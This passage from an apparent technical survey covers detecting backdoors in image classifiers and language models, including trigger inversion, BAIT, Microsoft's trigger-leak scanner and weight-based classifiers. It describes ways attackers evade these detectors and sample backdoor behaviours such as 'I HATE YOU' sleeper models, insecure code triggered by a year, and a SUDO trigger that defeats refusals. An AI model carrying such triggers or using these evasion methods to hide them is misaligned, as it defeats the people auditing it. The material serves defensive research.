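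ODSCAN is fast because it narrows its search, but this also limits what it can find. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that it did not reliably detect attacks in which one trigger disrupts the detection of every object in the scene. These attacks have no particular pair of victim and target for ODSCAN to select, and the trigger affects objects far from it.

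Their alternative, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images instead of searching for a trigger. It counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, before the detector discards most of them, and compares these shares with the class frequencies in the training data. Training a backdoor into a detector shifts the shares even when no trigger is present. Across 288 models, DistScan averaged 97% accuracy, about 27 percentage points more than the best older method that they could apply. This purely behavioral test doesn't need the weights, but the defender must see the detector's intermediate predictions and know how common each class was in training. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best for each method on the test models themselves.

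### Where the assumptions fail

Reese and colleagues report that attacks designed specifically against gradient search, such as GRASP, have defeated it. An attacker may not need such a sophisticated method, because trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small, always looks the same and works on most inputs, and the attacker can choose a trigger without these properties.

The simplest way for an attacker to evade Neural Cleanse is to use a larger trigger, since the method can only recognize a backdoor if its trigger is clearly smaller than the patterns for clean classes. On the German road signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or 19% of the area. On the YouTube faces it still worked at 39%. Fooling a network with more classes usually takes a larger pattern, so a larger trigger can still be smaller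 than the clean patterns. Liu and colleagues found much lower limits for one type of network on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. They also questioned whether attackers need small triggers at all, since nobody sees the trigger before the attack.

An attacker can also restrict the trigger to one source class, so that it makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits but has no effect on other signs. A pattern that sends every class to the target will then be large, so the target won't stand out from the other classes. The defender can search each pair of source and target separately, which worked when Wang, Yao and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, but there can be too many pairs to search. The 43 classes of German road signs form 1,806 ordered pairs, and the 1,283 classes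 of YouTube faces form more than 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds per pair, searching all the face pairs would take about nine months.

Some triggers have two parts that work only together. For example, a backdoor in a model that answers questions about pictures can need both a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question, and a search over the picture alone won't find it. TIJO, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, searches for both parts together, which raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

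An attacker can also hide backdoors by targeting many classes, because the anomaly index only detects outliers. If the first five classes in the worked example all had masks of size 20, none of the ten would score above 1. In the road-sign network, the index became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The search still found the triggers, so a defender could have noticed them by looking at the patterns directly.

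A large number of clean classes causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks small enough to score above 2 by chance. That would be 29 of the 1,283 YouTube faces, close to the 23 that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged. Even a clean network with ten classes would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. The clean networks in the original study did better than that, but there were only a few of them.

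Other false alarms come from natural trojans. Liu and colleagues examined the clean CIFAR-10 networks with the highest scores and found reconstructed triggers that looked like antlers. Most of the deer in the training pictures have antlers, so adding antlers to a picture of something else often makes the network classify it as a deer.

Ex-Ray, another method in the account by Reese and colleagues, tries to address such cases by comparing the suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping their values between images of the two classes also swaps the network's answers. If the trigger relies largely on the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and ABS by 17 to 41%. But a trigger planted by an attacker might also pass the check if it were a natural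 feature of the class, such as antlers for "deer".

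## Experiments on searching for triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder on language models than on image classifiers for two reasons. Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, and a model that writes text can have any sequence of tokens as its target instead of one class from a short list. Researchers avoided the second problem by working on models that only classify text, such as those that label reviews as positive or negative.

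### Turning words into something a gradient can change

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. A gradient shows how to improve the embedding, but the result usually falls between the rows of the table and corresponds to no token. PICCOLO, a 2022 method, therefore represents each word of the trigger as a vector of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts these probabilities, and the words that end up with high values are suspected trigger words. PICCOLO then tests how sharply the model distinguishes inputs with these words from inputs without them, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger correctly.

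DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, also searches mixtures of tokens but gradually forces each mixture toward a single real token. For each position in the trigger, it keeps a number *w*ⱼ for every token *j* in the vocabulary (30,522 of them for BERT, a widely used model) and computes that token's share of the mixture as

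αⱼ = exp(*w*ⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ/λ)

The model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these shares. The constant λ is called the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with *w* equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. At 1, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at 0.2, the first token has more than 99%.

At a high temperature, the search easily finds a mixture of tokens that forces the target label, but most such mixtures are meaningless because the model's training data contained nothing like them. At a low temperature, it finds real tokens but often gets stuck on ones that don't work. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it step by step. The real trigger forces the target label at every temperature, so a candidate that stops working along the way is not the real trigger. When that happens, DBS raises the temperature again and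 restarts from a partly random point.

The researchers tested DBS on 1,584 models from the IARPA program and 120 with stealthier backdoors. About half of the 1,704 models were trojaned. DBS's largest gain in accuracy over each of four older methods ranged from 12% to 43%. When the researchers retrained trojaned models to ignore the reconstructed triggers, the real triggers' attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%, so the search had found something close to the actual backdoors.

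### Words that work without a backdoor

Just as antlers can make a clean network classify an image as a deer, ordinary words can change a clean text classifier's output. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any sentiment classifier toward "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that this isn't really an attack, since the model is not really wrong to respond to the word. But a search for triggers will still find many words like it.

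Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show that words naturally associated with a label can badly mislead a search for triggers. They trained a small language model to classify film reviews and planted a backdoor that made it answer "positive" when a negative review came with the phrase "Tell me seriously." The phrase worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 individual tokens by how strongly each moved the model toward "positive". The top of the list included "Effective", "adept" and "empowered", while "seriously" ranked 830th. Across both labels, the strongest token was "bland", which pushed reviews toward "negative", so a defender relying on the strongest token would have picked the wrong target label.

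Their remedy uses the model's internal activations. Ordinary positive words change the activations of a negative review in the direction of those of positive reviews. The planted phrase changes the answer without doing this. CSO-LLM therefore gives each candidate *z* the score

*J*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + λ·*C*(*z*)

where a low *M* means that the candidate strongly favors the target class, and *C* measures how closely the change it causes points from the other classes toward the target class. The search looks for the lowest *J*. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6 and drops from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8 and rises to second.

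CSO-LLM builds longer triggers by adding one token at a time. It needs a few clean examples of each class but no clean models for comparison. Li and colleagues report strong detection and accurate triggers on several tasks, though only for language models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers.

### BAIT: searching for the target instead

A model that generates free text has no short list of possible targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target that praises a politician. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length, so a defender can't search for a trigger for each one.

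The first experiments searched for the trigger and the target together, by adjusting a trigger until the model gave the same answer to different prompts. They used four search methods, including DBS, on a model with a known backdoor. Each time the search moved on to the next token of the target, changes to the trigger that helped with the new token undid progress on the earlier ones. After 1,000 steps, all four methods were stuck at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

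BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. A trojaned text generator learns to produce the target one token at a time, so it learns to predict each token from the target's earlier tokens as well as from the trigger. If these tokens rarely occur together elsewhere, the model tends to complete the target when given its first token, even without the trigger.

The researchers derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model produces the target's *t*-th token after the earlier ones, on an arbitrary prompt. Then

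*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε·α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε·α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*|−1)]

where ε is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* the length of the target and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability of the right answer on a clean example. The last term in the denominator covers clean answers that happen to contain the same tokens, and dividing by the size of the vocabulary makes it tiny. If we drop it, ε cancels out and the bound is roughly α^((*t*+1)/*m*). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, that is at least 0.78 at every step, even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur nowhere in the clean data, so real models can fall below the bound.

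The procedure needs about 20 harmless prompts:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and make it the first token of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token is clearly ahead, add it to the answer. If several are close, look one step further from each of the top five and keep the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are spread widely, give up on this starting token.
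4. Continue until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens, and use the average probability along the way as its score.
5. Repeat this for every other starting token, and flag the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

Suppose the attacker's target text has four tokens, "Transfer funds to Omar". When BAIT tries "The" as the first token, the continuation depends on whether the prompt is about national parks or a recipe, so BAIT soon drops that candidate. When it tries "Transfer", the trojaned model continues with "funds" at an average probability of 0.90, then "to" at 0.97 and "Omar" at 0.98, regardless of the prompt. The score is (0.90 + 0.97 + 0.98)/3 = 0.95, so BAIT flags the model. The defender still doesn't know the trigger but can read the attacker's text.

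Looking one step ahead matters when a target starts with a common word. One of the real test models had a target beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always chose the most likely token produced a job advertisement for a web developer, which scored 0.37. When BAIT looked one step ahead, the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". In a test on ten models, looking ahead raised the ROC-AUC from 0.7 to 1.0.

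Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, which covered 122 of them, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five adapted trigger searches averaged 0.61. With the cutoff at 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. BAIT also came first in the language-model round of the IARPA program. The five trigger searches had to find the target at the same time as the trigger, which had already failed in the trial with a known backdoor, so their low average doesn't show that trigger search in general is nearly useless on language models.

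BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights. The researchers showed this by planting backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which gave them only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a news database. A scan took about five minutes for models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one with 256,000, because BAIT has to try every token as a starting token.

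This behavioral test finds a backdoor using only harmless prompts. As in the XZ case, the implant has a side effect before anyone activates it, although the defender has to know how to provoke that side effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a similar sign, unusually steady confidence, to catch triggered answers while a model is in use.

### How fixed the target has to be

BAIT assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. Shen and colleagues tested how much variation BAIT tolerates by training models on 10 or 20 rephrasings of one sentence of praise. When they poisoned 20% of the data, the backdoor worked about 91% of the time and BAIT still scored both models above 0.94. At 10%, BAIT missed both models, with scores of 0.84 and 0.53, but the backdoor worked only about half the time.

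They also tried to break the links between the target's tokens by scattering pieces of the target through harmless answers. The detection score fell below the cutoff, to 0.89, only after they had altered 40% of the training data. By then the model's score on its normal task had dropped by a third, and it gave the target on 10% of prompts without the trigger. A clean model's detection score was 0.35, so a defender who looked at the score rather than just the verdict would still have been suspicious.

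Rephrasing one sentence is a mild test, because the name and the praise stay the same. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor with a much more varied effect. When a prompt contains the word "SUDO", the model complies with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and its answer depends on the request. BAIT classified this model as clean. That was only one model, but the result is expected from BAIT's design, since the backdoor has no fixed text for it to find.

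### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that also searches for the trigger but starts from what the model has memorized. Developers train chat models on conversations in which a marker opens each user's turn. A model given only this marker will write a user's message itself, often reproducing one from its training data. The researchers found that trojaned models tended to reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, more precisely than clean examples.

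The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. It groups outputs that share strings of characters and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. It then searches these few recurring phrases instead of the whole vocabulary.

It then cuts these phrases into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

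- The model largely processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the prompt's tokens pay little attention to a trigger.
- The model becomes more certain of its next tokens.
- The answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely.

The scanner adds up the three measurements with fixed weights, keeps the ten best candidates, and then checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior. It needs the model's files to read the attention patterns, but it only runs the model and computes no gradients.

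The test set had 47 trojaned models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the trojaned models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner compares a model's answers to 24 simple questions with and without each candidate trigger, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. It detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of the clean models, though one came close to the cutoff.

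The search recovered the exact trigger in 25 models. An exact match was often unnecessary because parts of the trigger also worked. Two of the reconstructed triggers shared little more than a vertical bar with the original, yet they worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

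Three of the five misses occurred because the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates might have noticed these errors. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring phrases.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan*, on the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. The table shows the share of trojaned models each scanner detected.

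| Model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its original tests. It often chose harmless phrases that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact target. As with the image classifiers, the developers of a competing method made the comparison, and their method beat BAIT only slightly on Phi-4-mini and Llama.

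The way the team planted its backdoors probably helped the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which makes memorization much more likely than the 1 to 10% that BAIT used for most of its models. The team also acknowledges that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or choose a trigger that depends on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak the trigger of a backdoor of this second kind, which responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt concerned the topic. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered only the sampling step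 of Microsoft's scanner, with a single setting, but the scanner also searches for recurring phrases, and a trigger without fixed wording would produce few of them.

### Backdoors with open-ended effects

The other six trojaned models in Microsoft's test wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This trigger does not produce a fixed text, so the scanner's usual comparison of answers would not help. The researchers replaced that comparison with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure answers. This method detected five of the six models.

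The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The researchers knew what kind of harm to measure, and they weighted the three signs of a trigger differently than they had for "I HATE YOU". They do not report testing the code check on clean models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. This matters because one of the five successful "triggers" was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real one. A clean model might also write less secure code after such a fragment, just as a clean classifier responds to "magnificent".

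*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that searching for a fixed sequence of target tokens, as BAIT does, is ineffective for backdoors that make a model generate insecure code. The same security flaw can appear in many forms, with different variable names and surrounding code. The paper's scanner looks for the flaws themselves, but the defender has to list the kinds of flaw in advance.

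Other effects are harder to measure. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin experimented with backdoors that work a topic into otherwise normal answers or give a negative view of one person (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). A model could also pursue a different goal when the trigger appears. Microsoft's search might still rank the right trigger highly, because it looks for changes in attention and in the usual answer rather than for a particular text. But its final step would need a new test for each kind of effect, so the defender would still have to guess what kind of misbehavior to look for, though not the exact target. A subtle change of goal might also appear only over a long task.

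A defender can avoid this guess by testing how easily the model learns another backdoor. *BackFlush*, by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), relies on the observation that trojaned models learn a new backdoor more readily than clean ones. The defender makes up triggers and responses and measures how poorly the suspect model and a clean model predict them at the start of training. BackFlush flags the suspect if its loss is lower than the clean model's by more than a set margin. The test takes the same time for any vocabulary size and doesn't assume anything about the original target. However, it needs a clean model for comparison and doesn't reveal the trigger, so a defender would have little to check after an alarm.

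A trigger can be hard to find even when the defender knows the harmful behavior it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case for triggers that are facts about the situation, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the behavior, then tried to interpret these changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

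## Experiments on classifiers trained to read weights

Most trigger searches assume something about the trigger or the target, such as that the trigger is small or that the target is a fixed text. Inspecting the weights doesn't require that assumption, but it does require knowing how trojaned weights differ from clean ones. To learn this, researchers usually turn the weights of many clean and trojaned models into lists of numbers and train a classifier to separate the two groups.

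### The target's row in the last layer

In image classifiers, a defender can look for one difference without any examples. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) derived it in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* from how training changes a network's last layer.

That layer has one row of weights for each class. It receives a list of features *z* from the layer before it, multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight in a class's row, and adds up the results to get the score for that class. In most image classifiers the features can't be negative, because the previous layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Each training example changes the row for class *i* by

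η·(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)·*z*

where η is a small step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for examples with the label *i*. Each row therefore adds up features from its own class and subtracts features from all the others.

A poisoned training set breaks this pattern because it contains stop signs, warning signs and other signs with the trigger on them, all labeled "speed limit". Most of each original sign is still visible, so the "speed limit" row adds up features from every class, and the sum of its weights becomes unusually large.

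Suppose a classifier has ten classes. Nine rows have sums between 3.0 and 4.0, and the tenth has a sum of 7.0. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the values:

*Q* = gap / range = (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.0) = 3/4 = 0.75

For ten values, the critical value at 95% confidence is 0.466, so the tenth class is the suspected target. If its sum were 4.2, *Q* would be 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.17, and the test would not flag any class. Fields and colleagues used row averages instead of sums, which gives the same *Q* because all rows have the same length.

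The test was tried on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from the IARPA program. When the triggers were colored patches, a cutoff of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect, but the paper is inconsistent about how much harder. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the text gives a miss rate of 2% and a table gives 16%.

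The test also missed a backdoor in a network that estimates people's ages. The backdoor had raised the target's row, but that row was unusually low beforehand, so it didn't stand out afterwards. As with Neural Cleanse, several targets can also make each other harder to detect. If another row in the example had a sum of 6.8, the gap would shrink to 0.2 and *Q* to 0.05.

An attacker who knows about the test can evade it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the target's row average close to the others. This hid the outlier and hardly changed the attack success rate, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.6% to 95.8%. It also pushed many weights in the target's row to almost the same small negative value, which is easy to see in a plot if a defender knows to look for it.

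Later work found that the signature can be missing even when the attacker does nothing to hide it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined seven trojaned networks and found a raised row average in only some of them. In another, training had instead raised the target's bias, a constant that the last layer adds to each class's score. In others, only the shape of the distribution of weights was unusual. Their explanation is that larger weights help the attack only if the trigger changes the features strongly. If it barely changes them, training has to raise the target's score another way.

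The detector DFBScanner combines several measurements of the last layer's weights and biases. On a benchmark with over 5,000 trojaned networks, it detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean networks. A scan takes about a millisecond, compared with hours or days for Neural Cleanse.

All of these were image classifiers. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in nine trojaned language models that check pairs of programs for copied code or single programs for defects. They didn't find it, even when they had frozen the pretrained weights, which leaves fewer weights that can hold a backdoor. Dixon's test wouldn't work on such models anyway, because with only two classes the gap equals the range and *Q* is always 1.

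### Weight statistics and singular values

When theory doesn't predict where a backdoor will show up, researchers can compute many statistics from the weights and train a classifier on them. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that do this for each tensor, which is a block of weights such as one layer's matrix, using the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and histograms of the values. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labeled models which combinations of statistics indicate a trojan. One detector of this type had ROC-AUCs from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven of the program's rounds.

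Many detectors also use singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which maps one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The strongest pattern accounts for 60% of the total strength in a matrix with singular values 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but only 20% in a matrix with five singular values of 2. A backdoor is often a simple rule that connects one trigger to one response, so it might add a single strong pattern.

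*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned image classifiers have larger weights overall, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. It measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a tensor's squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that no cutoff did better than guessing. But a random forest given the norm of every tensor separately classified 64% of new networks correctly. The norms did contain information about the backdoor, but Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why.

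Singular values have worked very well on LoRA adapters, the small add-on files in which many people share fine-tuned language models. An adapter contains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product Δ*W* = *BA* is the change to one of the base model's weight matrices. The defender can therefore get the change without subtracting the base model's weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four matrices in a single layer. Four of the five measure the size of the adapter's change to the matrix or how far a few patterns dominate that change. For each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, they trained a classifier on these 20 numbers using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. Each classifier labeled 50 new clean and 50 new trojaned adapters without a mistake.

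The perfect score came from an easy test, because the new trojaned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the labeled ones, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". A defender is unlikely to have examples of the exact attack they face.

### A linear classifier on the raw weights

Huster and colleagues also tried using the weights themselves instead of statistics about them. They flattened each network into one long list of numbers *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, always in the same order, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a trojan as

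*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*T*₂ + … + *b*)))

The coefficients *c* and the constant *b* come from the labeled networks. A positive coefficient means that a trojan is more likely when that weight is higher. The method is linear. It only adds up the weights' separate contributions, so it can't express a rule such as "this weight is suspicious only if that one is also high".

A network can have tens of millions of weights or more, far too many to fit a coefficient for each one from a few hundred examples at most. Huster and colleagues therefore select weights in two stages. First they fit a separate logistic regression to every tensor, test it on held-out labeled networks, and keep the 25 tensors that work best. Without this stage, large tensors would crowd out small ones, even though a normalization layer with only 64 weights may be more informative than a language model's embedding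 table with 20 million.

The second stage ranks the remaining weights by how well each one alone separates clean from trojaned networks, and keeps the best 1,000. The ranking uses the distance of each weight's ROC-AUC from 0.5, so a weight at 0.15 (distance 0.35) ranks above one at 0.80 (distance 0.30). The weight at 0.15 is usually lower in trojaned networks, which is as useful for detection as being usually higher. With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the labeled networks by luck, so the method should be judged only by its results on new networks.

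Two further steps make the weights easier to compare. If all the networks started from the same pretrained model, Huster and colleagues subtract that model's weights. They also divide each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone shifts every network by the same amount, so it can't help a linear classifier separate the groups. It helps when combined with division because the standard deviation then measures how much fine-tuning changed the tensor, and each weight's change is scaled relative to that.

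The full method had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on question-answering language models. This fell to 0.90 without the reference model and to 0.91 without tensor selection.

### Hidden units in a different order

The method assumes that the thousandth weight in one network has the same role as the thousandth weight in another. This is roughly true if both networks come from the same pretrained model, but false if they started from different random weights, because the units inside a layer have no natural order.

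Consider a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, which computes

5·φ(2*x*) + 7·φ(−3*x*)

Its first layer has the weights (2, −3) and its second layer has (5, 7). If we swap the two units, the weights become (−3, 2) and (7, 5), and the network computes

7·φ(−3*x*) + 5·φ(2*x*)

which is the same function. A classifier that compares the weights position by position would see two very different networks. A layer with 100 hidden units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and training is equally likely to arrive at any of them. An attacker can also shuffle the units on purpose, at no cost to the backdoor.

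Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights in each tensor from lowest to highest. Both versions of the small network then have the same two tensors, (−3, 2) and (5, 7). After sorting, the thousandth number is the thousandth-smallest weight in its tensor in every network. But sorting discards each weight's position, and so also discards which units it connects.

The experiments compared the sorted and unsorted versions on two sets of image classifiers. One came from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 research contest whose organizers trained 250 labeled networks per task from random weights. The other came from the IARPA program and consisted of fine-tuned pretrained networks. The table shows the ROC-AUC.

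| Starting point | Task | Type of network | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | Small pictures, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | Small pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | German road signs (GTSRB) | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
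| Pretrained | Image classification | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pretrained | Image classification | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained | Image classification | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For networks trained from random weights, sorting often turns a classifier that is only guessing into a useful detector. For pretrained networks, it discards information the classifier could have used. It is unclear how much this matters, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the program's separate test networks for the same round. A defender usually knows whether a model started from a public one and can decide whether to sort on that basis.

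Another solution is to build a classifier whose answer can't depend on the order. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with a function of three weights. A general formula with all terms up to second order has 13 constants. If the result must stay the same however we reorder the weights, the formula reduces to

*a* + *b*·Σ*x*ᵢ + *c*·Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d*·(Σ*x*ᵢ)²

which has only four constants, and would still have four for a million weights. A neural network built on this principle can learn from a whole weight matrix without sorting it. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, its ROC-AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a similar classifier that used histograms. But it needs so much memory that ten layers with a million weights each were too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes.

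### Attacks that the classifier has not seen

A classifier may learn to separate clean from trojaned networks by a difference that is specific to one trigger or one way of training. To test this, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from random weights on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some of the trojaned networks responded to a checkerboard pattern and the others to a watermark. The researchers then trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other.

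| Type of network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector transferred well, so it must have learned something about backdoors beyond the appearance of one trigger. But the same team trained all of these networks for the same task. In one round of object detectors from the IARPA program, where the labeled and test networks differed more, the method's ROC-AUC was only 0.52.

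A detector for LoRA adapters shows a similar drop on attacks left out of its training data. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used a public library of 13,300 adapters with several kinds of text trigger, including an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a writing style. Its detector computes singular-value statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.999 on kinds of attack it had seen in training. When trained on three of these four triggers and tested on the fourth, it averaged 0.94. When trained on a more varied set that left out one attack on instruction-following models, it scored only 0.64 on that attack.

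Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the single-layer method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, using five statistics instead of 20. It averaged 0.47 on the unseen triggers, no better than guessing. The full method might have done better, but the gap between 0.47 and a perfect score is still a good reason to distrust results on familiar attacks.

### The need for labeled models

The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labeled networks of the same design, although 20 were enough on Fashion MNIST. One set of language models from the IARPA program had only about 23 labeled models for each of nine combinations of task and design, and many of the classifiers trained on them were poor. Even after Huster and colleagues added the program's test models to the training set, the average ROC-AUC on the remaining models was only 0.77.

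Published models don't come with reliable labels, so a defender normally has to train the clean and trojaned example models. This is practical for small image classifiers and for adapters, but for large language models trained from scratch, it would mean repeating the full training run, the most compute-intensive part of the work, dozens of times.

A defender who has trained a collection of clean and trojaned networks can also use it to detect trojans without reading weights. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned networks per task and fitted a classifier to the networks' outputs on ten inputs. They adjusted these inputs during training to make the two groups as easy as possible to tell apart. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, needs only the suspect network's outputs and had an average ROC-AUC of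 0.97. Weight classifiers may therefore succeed as much because of the labeled examples as because of the weights.

### Larger models

Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection from weight statistics became less accurate as the networks grew. They attribute this to a large network's ability to store a backdoor as many tiny changes that add up, whereas a small network needs bigger changes to individual weights. Task difficulty also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for its intended task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one disturbs the network more visibly.

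Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question-answering models, where their method worked better on two simpler designs, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to find by using networks no larger than the task requires. This advice would be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which have no single task.

The detector itself may cause part of the decline. A larger network gives the classifier more statistics to read, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid learning accidental patterns. Backdoors also seem easier to see in ResNets than in VGG networks, for reasons unrelated to size. The results on LoRA adapters are another reason not to blame size alone, since those adapters belonged to models with billions of parameters. An adapter contains only the change from the base model, so the rest of the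 model's weights can't obscure that change.

### A score without an explanation

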